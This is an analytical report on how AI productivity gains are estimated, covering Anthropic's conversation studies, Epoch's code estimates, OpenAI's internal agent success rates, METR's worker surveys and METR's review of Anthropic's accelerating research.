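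Time spent checking the AI's work could greatly reduce the estimated saving. If AI cuts the time for a 90-minute task by 80%, the task takes 18 minutes. Adding 20 minutes of checking would reduce the saving to 58%, and adding 72 minutes instead would eliminate it.

Anthropic validated only Claude's estimates of how long tasks take without AI. On 1,000 software tasks with tracked times, Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This is a respectable result given that Claude saw only each task's title and description, but it overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Anthropic had no such record of how long people spend on a task with Claude.

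Anthropic then extrapolated to the whole US economy and calculated that current AI, if everyone adopted it over ten years, would add 1.8% a year to labour productivity growth. It matched conversations to the job tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and applied the savings to the whole of each task. METR argued in its May note that the savings probably hold for only part of each task. Suppose a secretary spends ten hours a week on memos, and Claude can do two of those hours' worth five times faster. The same memos now take 8.4 hours, a gain of 19%. If the secretary fills the spare time with extra memos that Claude drafts quickly, memos still take ten hours a week, and the speedup measured from transcripts is still a factor of 5.

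In January Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise on a million conversations from November 2025. The average task would have taken a person 3.1 hours alone and took about 15 minutes with Claude, a ratio of about 12. The unaided time may be higher than in the earlier study partly because that study took the median for each kind of task, which gives less weight to very long tasks.

The new version also allowed for failure. Claude judged that 67% of the chats had succeeded, and Anthropic multiplied the logarithm of each task's speedup by its success rate. This reduced the projected gain from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year, or to 1.0 for requests that companies' own software sends to Claude. For the average chat, Anthropic's method lowers the speedup from a factor of 12.4 to 5.4. The expected-time formula, which assumes that people redo every failed task by hand, lowers it to 2.4.

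Task selection affects success rates as well as savings. Anthropic's fitted line for the chats would fall to 50% success at a task length of about 19 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for the single requests from companies' software. METR's benchmark gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a time horizon of about two hours. The 19-hour figure is not a time horizon in METR's sense, because chat users choose which tasks to bring and correct Claude along the way.

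By February 2026 the estimated unaided time had fallen by about two minutes, which Anthropic (2026) attributed to less complex requests as casual use grew. In June Anthropic (2026) warned that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. The median chat that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of messages, but the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single prompt. A single prompt gives a model little evidence of how long the person worked, and METR's rule would count it as ten minutes.

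### Epoch's estimate from finished code

Epoch AI's study of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, adapted Deng's method to finished, public code. It covered 7,524 changes that OpenAI accepted between April 2025 and June 2026, and focused on 41 core contributors. Three AI models estimated how long each change would take an unaided engineer who already knew the code, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It then spread those hours evenly over the days the contributor worked on the change.

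| Quarter | Days with accepted work, all 41 contributors | Days worth 12 or more unaided hours | Days worth 24 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The 2.0% at the start is only two days, so the rise from about 1% in late 2025 is the firmer evidence of a trend. An engineer can't work more than 24 hours in a day, so if the estimates are right, AI must have saved time on the days in the last column.

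The estimates may be too high, however. For the typical change, the highest of the three models' figures was 2.5 times the lowest. If all the estimates were too high by that much, a day estimated at 24 hours of work would contain only 9.6, which a person could do by hand. Deng's validation doesn't apply to these estimates, because her judge read whole transcripts and Epoch's models had only the accepted change and its description. Epoch treats the figures as an upper bound on time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

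All of these hours are unaided human time. Epoch did not measure how long the contributors worked, and its data omits attempts that never led to an accepted change. A contributor who spent 14 hours in a day producing 24 hours' worth of code has a time savings factor of 1.7, and one who spent four hours has a factor of 6, but Epoch's data does not distinguish between them.

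## Company records of agents working without help

In 2026 OpenAI began publishing how often coding agents in its own research organisation finish tasks without help. Transcripts can't supply this figure because they record what a person and an agent achieved together. Researchers gave the agents these tasks in the course of their jobs, so the results are the closest real-world counterpart to a benchmark's success rates.

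### How OpenAI judges success

OpenAI published its first results on September 6, for January to July, and a longer series with an updated method on November 18. The November series gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The human hours are estimates, not measurements of people doing the tasks. For the September results, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts sessions into categories, to judge whether each task succeeded. The time estimates appear alongside the classifier's judgments, so an AI model probably produced them too. OpenAI describes them only as the time "a human would take", which could mean a colleague who knows the code or a skilled outsider.

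The September results also leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Suppose that 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear. The reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. Unclear outcomes are probably most common where the request was vague, so the published rates mainly describe tasks with clearer requests.

The November figures allow a rough estimate of a time horizon. If the typical lengths in the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's curve fits both October rates with a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The same calculation gives about 50 minutes for March. The horizon would then have doubled about every five months, compared with about three months on METR's benchmark for models since 2024. The data can't show whether the curve is the right shape, because a curve with two unknowns always fits two points exactly.

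### Why the kind of work matters

The averages combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. OpenAI reported success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models for users. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), lists two more kinds of task from the same report. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories for August to October.

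| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |
| *Broad category:* communication | 69% |
| *Broad category:* analysis | 58% |
| *Broad category:* research infrastructure | 43% |

Human time also means different things in different rows. A person who monitors a training run for three hours may spend most of that time waiting for something to go wrong, while a person who writes serving code for three hours works throughout. If the estimate counts hours at the desk, an agent gets the same credit for completing either task, but it saves much less active work by monitoring the run.

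The differences also make the trend hard to interpret, because the average success rate depends on which tasks people hand over. Suppose an agent succeeds on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If monitoring makes up a tenth of its work, its average success rate is 30%. If monitoring grows to four tenths, the average rises to 47%, even though the agent has not improved at either kind of task.

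Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. OpenAI's September data support that warning. Between January and August, the number of words agents wrote for technical help and for monitoring runs, the kinds of work they do best, grew notably. But researchers also delegated more high-level and longer tasks over the same period, which would tend to lower success rates. Without the March success rates for each kind of work, it's impossible to say how much of the rise from 23% to 46% came from better models.

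### One system with two horizons

In September OpenAI reported that in the previous six months "over half of successful 4-8 hour tasks involved 1 or more interventions". This covers only tasks that succeeded, but the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* claimed that jobs of this length needed a human to step in more than half the time. If 40 of 100 tasks succeeded and people intervened in 22 of those, OpenAI's statement would be true, but the share of all 100 tasks with an intervention could be anywhere from 22%, if nobody intervened in the failures, to 82%, if somebody intervened in every one.

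The body of OpenAI's September post does not define an intervention. It gives the figure as evidence that agents still need "significant human steering", which could cover anything from answering a question to correcting a wrong approach. Under a broad definition, more of the successes count as assisted. An agent might also have succeeded without the intervention, since people sometimes step in to speed things up or because they have changed their minds.

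Even so, the finding shows that the same system can have two very different time horizons. Suppose agents with occasional help from researchers succeed on half of tasks that take a person 5.7 hours, which gives them an assisted 50% horizon of 5.7 hours. If more than half of those successes involved an intervention, the agents finished fewer than a quarter of the tasks alone. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.9, that corresponds to an unassisted horizon of less than 1 hour and 40 minutes. This estimate assumes the agents would have failed every task where they got help, so the real unassisted horizon lies between the two figures.

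OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were finishing fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. The two statements are compatible because OpenAI's definition of the intern allows for human direction.

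Anthropic's internal measure depends even more on supervision. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic calculated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The calculation gives more weight to work that takes people longer, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Infobae adds that none of the measured tasks ran fully autonomously, so the figure would be zero if it counted only fully autonomous work. The 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%.

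OpenAI's September and November series aren't directly comparable either, because the September successes include tasks on which people intervened, while the headline November figures include only tasks that agents finished alone.

The number of interventions doesn't measure how much supervision time they took. On a six-hour task, a researcher who intervenes five times by typing one sentence each time would save far more time than one who intervenes once but spends 90 minutes finding a bug.

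### What an agent-workday measures

OpenAI also reports how long its agents run, counting eight hours of continuous agent work as one agent-workday. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. The figures cover everyone in the organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and most of their agent use.

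By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, 11 times the level in May. That is about 46 hours of agent work a day for each researcher, the equivalent of nearly two agents running around the clock.

The August figure is per human workday, while the October figure, according to Infobae, is per calendar day, including weekends. If researchers work five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per human workday. Agent run time would then have grown about 2.6-fold between August and October, rather than the 1.8-fold found by comparing the published figures directly.

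Most researchers may also be far from the average of 5.7 agent-workdays a day. For example, if nine researchers each ran two agent-workdays a day and one ran 39, the average would be 5.7. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at OpenAI's list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at their daily peak, and more than a tenth had at least 16. In the September data, these peaks included subagents that other agents had started.

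Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, notes that 3.1 agent-workdays can sound like three additional researchers. But agent run time has no fixed relation to useful work, as three invented attempts at an eight-hour task show:

| What the agent does | Agent-workdays | Unaided human work completed |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds after two hours | 0.25 | 8 hours |
| Succeeds after two hours with three subagents working alongside it throughout | 1 | 8 hours |
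| Fails after running for a whole day | 3 | None |

The least useful attempt has the highest count. A faster model would need fewer agent-workdays for the same work, so the figure could fall as agents improve.

Calculating a productivity multiple would also require the researcher's own time, which run time doesn't measure. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the agent-workday figure doesn't count discoveries, successful experiments or improvements to models either. OpenAI warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal.

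### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses these company figures to argue that benchmark horizons mislead. Naam puts the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work. Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, and Naam reads it as an 80% horizon of about nine minutes. The Google chart covers only one period, so it shows no trend.

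Naam compares these figures with benchmark-based estimates for the newest models. METR's chart stops at Claude Mythos Preview, so Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models that METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points. Extending that pattern gives horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' respective figures.

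The 16-minute figure already includes an adjustment in OpenAI's favour, because Naam raised the company's reported success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. Naam accepts that an expert in a particular field can be up to ten times faster than the general programmers METR times, but argues that this can't explain a 33-fold or 41-fold gap.

The essay also claims that the gap is widening. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than would be predicted by METR's trend or by AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania discusses the chart in a dispute with a critic who had cited METR's trend and the Epoch index as evidence that very powerful AI is close.

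### How much of the gap has an ordinary explanation

Part of the gap may depend on whose time the estimates refer to. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same issues. If OpenAI's estimates refer to people who know its code, dividing the 33-fold gap by that range leaves a factor of 1.8 to 6.6. The same calculation for Google leaves 2.3 to 8.2. If the estimates refer to a general engineer, this explanation doesn't apply. OpenAI could settle the question by asking some of its researchers to time themselves on tasks the classifier had already assessed.

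The standard for success also differs. METR's benchmark mostly counts a task as done when the result passes an automated check, whereas a company's record may count it as done only when the result was useful to the researcher. In METR's grading of bug fixes, requiring a maintainer's approval cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon about sixfold. Multiplying this by the contractors' factor of 5 to 18 gives a gap of 30 to 108, which includes both of Naam's figures. The two effects may overlap, and both measurements come from small samples at a 50% success rate, so the match is suggestive at best. Still, METR's chart and OpenAI's records could both be accurate for what they measure.

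Vague and impossible requests shorten time horizons proportionally more at high success rates. The hypothetical agent in the benchmark discussion had a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. If 15% of its requests are impossible to complete as written, it must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it does only on tasks shorter than six minutes. Its 50% horizon falls by about a third, from two hours to 81 minutes. If 20% of requests were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

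Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, and an appendix to the essay tests how much it changes the answer. Naam concludes that the overall argument still holds. But the exact number of minutes is uncertain, because estimating the share of impossible requests as 10% instead of 15% would change an 80% horizon a great deal, and few people could say which figure is right for their own colleagues' requests.

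Agents in company records also work under different conditions from agents in benchmarks. Nobody interrupts a benchmark agent that seems to be going wrong, so it sometimes recovers. At a company, a researcher who sees an agent heading in a strange direction will often step in after a minute, and the run isn't recorded as an autonomous success. If some of those agents would have recovered, the time horizon estimated from the company's records is too short.

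The benchmark horizons of nine and six hours were projected from another index, not measured. If the newest models' true horizons were half as long, the gaps would also halve, to about 17 and 21.

These explanations account better for the size of the gap than for its growth. If outsiders always take ten times as long as insiders, or a fixed share of requests is always impossible, every horizon shrinks by a constant factor and the doubling time stays the same. Only something that changes over time could slow the growth. One possible cause is the shift towards higher-level tasks that OpenAI described in September, since such tasks are probably vaguer than a request to fix one script.

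Another possible explanation is that agents have improved more on long tasks than on short ones. Calculating from the two published October rates gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, compared with about 13 minutes for March. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold over the same months. The 80% figures are very rough because they lie far below the two-hour tasks that the calculation starts from, and they are close to Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, because Naam adjusted the data. But this pattern would produce the slow growth Naam reports, even while agents became much more useful on tasks of several hours.

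Naam therefore has good grounds for saying that an agent's 80% horizon on a benchmark should not be read as the length of job it will finish four times out of five at work. The claim that METR's charts are wrong is weaker, because METR defines its horizons by how long newcomers take on self-contained tasks that a program can mostly score.

### Why a 16-minute horizon can still save hours

An 80% success rate is a strict requirement, and people don't need it to save time. With OpenAI's success rates, the break-even formula from earlier gives the most time a researcher can spend instructing and checking before the saving disappears, if failed attempts leave nothing usable:

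| Task length | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 41 minutes | 83 minutes |
| 6 hours | 47 minutes | 126 minutes |

In March, the agent saved almost no time for a researcher who spends 40 minutes supervising each three-hour task. In October, the same task took 137 minutes on average, a time savings factor of 1.3. The agents in both months were far from succeeding on 80% of such tasks.

The 80% horizon is the more useful number when failures are hard to spot. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that seems complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If finding such mistakes in a three-hour task takes 90 minutes, even October's agents take up more of people's time than they save.

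## What workers report and what whole organisations achieve

OpenAI's records show how long agents run and how often they finish alone, but not how much of a researcher's time they save. Asking the people who use the agents is the easiest way to find out. Their answers depend on which times they compare, so the same working week can produce an estimated gain of 10% or 290%.

### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had programmed for 12 years but had used coding agents for only seven months. METR asked one question about speed, meaning how much longer people's tasks would take without AI. It asked three about value, which it defined as whatever the person, their team or their leadership would find valuable:

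- how many months the person would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of the person, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement
- what fraction of the value the person would have produced without AI

The median answer on speed was 3 times. The medians on value were between 1.4 and 2 times.

METR illustrates the difference with someone who spends four hours of the working week building a small website with AI. By hand it would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours, so without AI the person would not have built it. Assume a 40-hour week, with no help from AI on the other 36 hours:

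| What the person has in mind | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The work they would have done without AI | 40 ÷ 40 | 1.0 |
| Value, if the website is worth one ordinary working day | (36 + 8) ÷ 40 | 1.1 |
| Everything they did this week | (36 + 120) ÷ 40 | 3.9 |
| The website alone | 120 ÷ 4 | 30 |

All four answers are correct, and a person asked how much faster AI makes them could reasonably give any one. METR suspects that Anthropic's employees have the third in mind when they answer the company's internal surveys, and that this makes their figures too high.

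METR expected a wider gap between speed and value than its respondents reported, because it thought many people were using AI for extras like the website. Fewer people may do this than METR assumed. But METR also has the impression that people often think in terms of speed, so some may have reported speed when asked about value.

Another advantage of the months question is that a month includes every hour spent instructing agents, checking their work and sitting in meetings, so people can't leave those hours out. When asked about particular tasks, they have to remember how long each one took. If a job that takes 20 hours by hand took 10 hours with AI, including four hours of checking, someone who forgets the checking will report a factor of 3.3 instead of 2.

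Asking directly about checking time would avoid this, but only if people can say how they divide their time. METR asked respondents how they split their working hours between activities and how they review AI output, but it did not have the capacity to analyse the answers fully. Impossible time allocations were by far the most common fault in the data. METR flagged a response if the lowest figures a person gave for each activity added up to at least 150% of their working time, equivalent to 60 hours in a 40-hour week. People who make errors of that size cannot reliably say whether checking takes 10% or 20% of their week.

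### Reasons to doubt the size

On one of METR's value questions, the median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

The 2025 estimate matches what programmers in METR's early-2025 trial believed about their own speed. But that trial measured a slowdown, so the match shows only that the two groups had similar beliefs. The survey's respondents were different people doing different work, and some may really have gained. METR considers averages as high as 2 plausible as a description of beliefs and "not implausible" as true gains, but suspects that many respondents would have given lower answers if they had thought longer.

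The three value questions provide a partial check, because they should give similar answers. Someone who would have needed two months to match last month's work should also say they would have produced about half the value in one month. METR designed these two questions to agree, but the answers differed meaningfully. It also expected the question about copies to give higher figures, since several people lose time coordinating, but did not clearly find this. The answers to the different questions were only moderately correlated.

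METR removed 10 of its original 359 respondents because their answers had too many faults. Only about a third of respondents gave answers with no faults. Most of the main results do not depend on how strict this filter is, but the median of 3 for speed can change.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others gave descriptions that did not match METR's sense of what agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought that "speed" or "quantity" fit the gain better than "value". The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

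METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have lowered their estimates because they knew about the trial, which could have brought them closer to the truth or made them overcorrect. They may also do work that AI helps less, or be less able to switch to work that it helps more. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that knowing about the trial brought its staff closer to the truth.

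The sample is also unlikely to be representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. METR paid about 70% of respondents an average of $200 each.

### What people would give up

Besides asking for time estimates, METR asked people what they would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep them for one month.

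Suppose, as a rough approximation, that a worker's pay equals the value of their work and that losing AI would reduce their pay by the value lost. Someone willing to give up 29% of a month's pay would then expect to produce 71% as much without AI. That implies that AI multiplies the value of their work by 1 ÷ 0.71, or about 1.4, which is at the bottom of the range from the value questions.

Neither assumption holds for most employees. An employer bears most of the loss if a worker loses access to AI, so an employee who doubles their output with AI might still refuse to give up a tenth of their salary. On the other hand, people may pay to avoid tedious work even if AI saves them no time. METR considers the evidence weak for these reasons and because it did not know respondents' salaries. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the salaries from each respondent's employer and location, and by those estimates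 some respondents would have paid more than they earned.

METR suggests three improvements. Researchers could actually take AI away for a month from some randomly chosen respondents, so that their answers have consequences. They could ask employers instead of workers, since employers receive most of the benefit. They could also ask what people would give up to keep other tools, because the 29% of salary that workers would give up for AI would mean little if they would give up as much for a calendar program.

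### Anthropic's twelvefold poll

The largest gap between what workers report and what their organisation achieves comes from Anthropic. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had judged how far its models could automate research earlier in the year mainly from a survey of 16 employees, because the models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests. In the report on its own survey, METR advised AI companies to ask about value instead of speed and to poll enough people. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 130 people on Slack.

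The reported gains kept growing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what the fourfold figure for Mythos could mean. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI assistance but worked four times as fast at everything, including coding, meetings and thinking. The author thought a gain of that kind very unlikely.

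METR published a larger review on November 5, after working with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. METR could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, spending on agents, surveys of AI's effect by team and about 15 interviews, among other evidence, according to its summary, reprinted in thezvi's newsletter *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls and interviews, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure from a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes the October result as working "up to" 12 times faster, so the news reports disagree on whether 12 was an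 average and whether it referred to speed or productivity.

METR also measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, using the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on this and its other evidence, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

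The two results measure different things:

| | Staff polls | Benchmark progress |
|---|---|---|
| Result | About 12 times | 1.9 times |
| What it describes | One person's work | The rise in the company's model scores |
| Compared with | The same person today without AI | The company before October 2025 |
| Kind of time | Human time | Elapsed time |

Anthropic's staff were already using Claude in the earlier period used for comparison, but this can explain only a little of the gap. If AI had already made them 1.3 times as productive, the figure METR's survey respondents estimated for March 2025, a twelvefold gain over working without AI would still be a ninefold gain over the earlier period.

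Infobae reports that METR called the poll very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because a gain for individuals is not the same as faster progress for the whole company. METR also found the employees' reports hard to interpret, but considered them consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress.

### How 12 can become 2

An invented example shows how someone could sincerely answer 12 when the actual gain is much smaller. A researcher works a 40-hour week, during which agents produce output that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The researcher spends 10 hours instructing agents and working alongside them, 10 hours checking and correcting their output, and 20 hours in meetings, reading and deciding what to try next.

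| What the calculation includes | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Only the time spent instructing and working alongside agents | 120 ÷ 10 | 12 |
| Checking and correcting as well | 120 ÷ 20 | 6 |
| Only the half of the output that was worth producing | 60 ÷ 20 | 3 |
| The rest of the week as well | (60 + 20) ÷ 40 | 2 |

The numbers could be very different for a real researcher, but each adjustment has some support. People easily forget to count the time they spend checking, as the impossible time allocations in METR's survey suggest. The work that AI doesn't shorten can greatly limit the overall gain on its own. If AI made people 12 times faster at 52% of their work and did nothing for the other 48%, they would be 1.9 times as productive overall.

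Lower-value work is harder to measure. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours quotes an Anthropic researcher who said that colleagues found very promising directions because they could give Claude ten ideas and "just see what sticks". Testing all ten by hand might take ten times as long, but someone without AI would have tested only the best one or two. The extra tests are still worth something, because one of the unlikely ideas may work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly calls the eightfold growth in merged code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

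Research also needs computing power, so a researcher who thinks of experiments twice as fast may only lengthen the queue for computers. Suppose progress depends equally on researchers' work and computing power, so that doubling either one alone multiplies the pace by the square root of two, or about 1.4. Researchers' output would then have to rise about 3.6-fold to make progress 1.9 times as fast without more computing power.

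The company's progress is therefore not an upper limit on how much AI helps its staff. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, which would make AI's contribution about 1.7 times. With the same equal split, researchers' output would have risen about 2.9-fold, far less than 12-fold. The equal split is only an assumption, but the result is compatible with Kwa's analysis of merged code, where the estimated gain from coding agents was above 2 times in every model if the new code was as good as the old.

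METR's findings count against waiting for computers as the main explanation. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power for training or experiments would significantly slow progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### How firm the 1.9 is

The benchmark figure may be too high. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for this, he estimates that progress is only 1.4 times as fast. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress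 look faster.

Other evidence supports the higher figure. METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and almost every version showed progress at about twice the earlier rate. Including unreleased models raised the estimate above the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. The index may also miss some progress, because AI's mathematics scores have not sped up much even though AI has been solving famous open problems. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that METR's conclusion did not rest mainly on the scores, which were just the main part of its reasoning that Anthropic left in the public report.

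METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says the removed evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but outsiders can't check this or see how METR arrived at the 80%. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

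The exact figure matters because Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August its public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that this report understated the acceleration. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, 80,000 Hours reports. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models.
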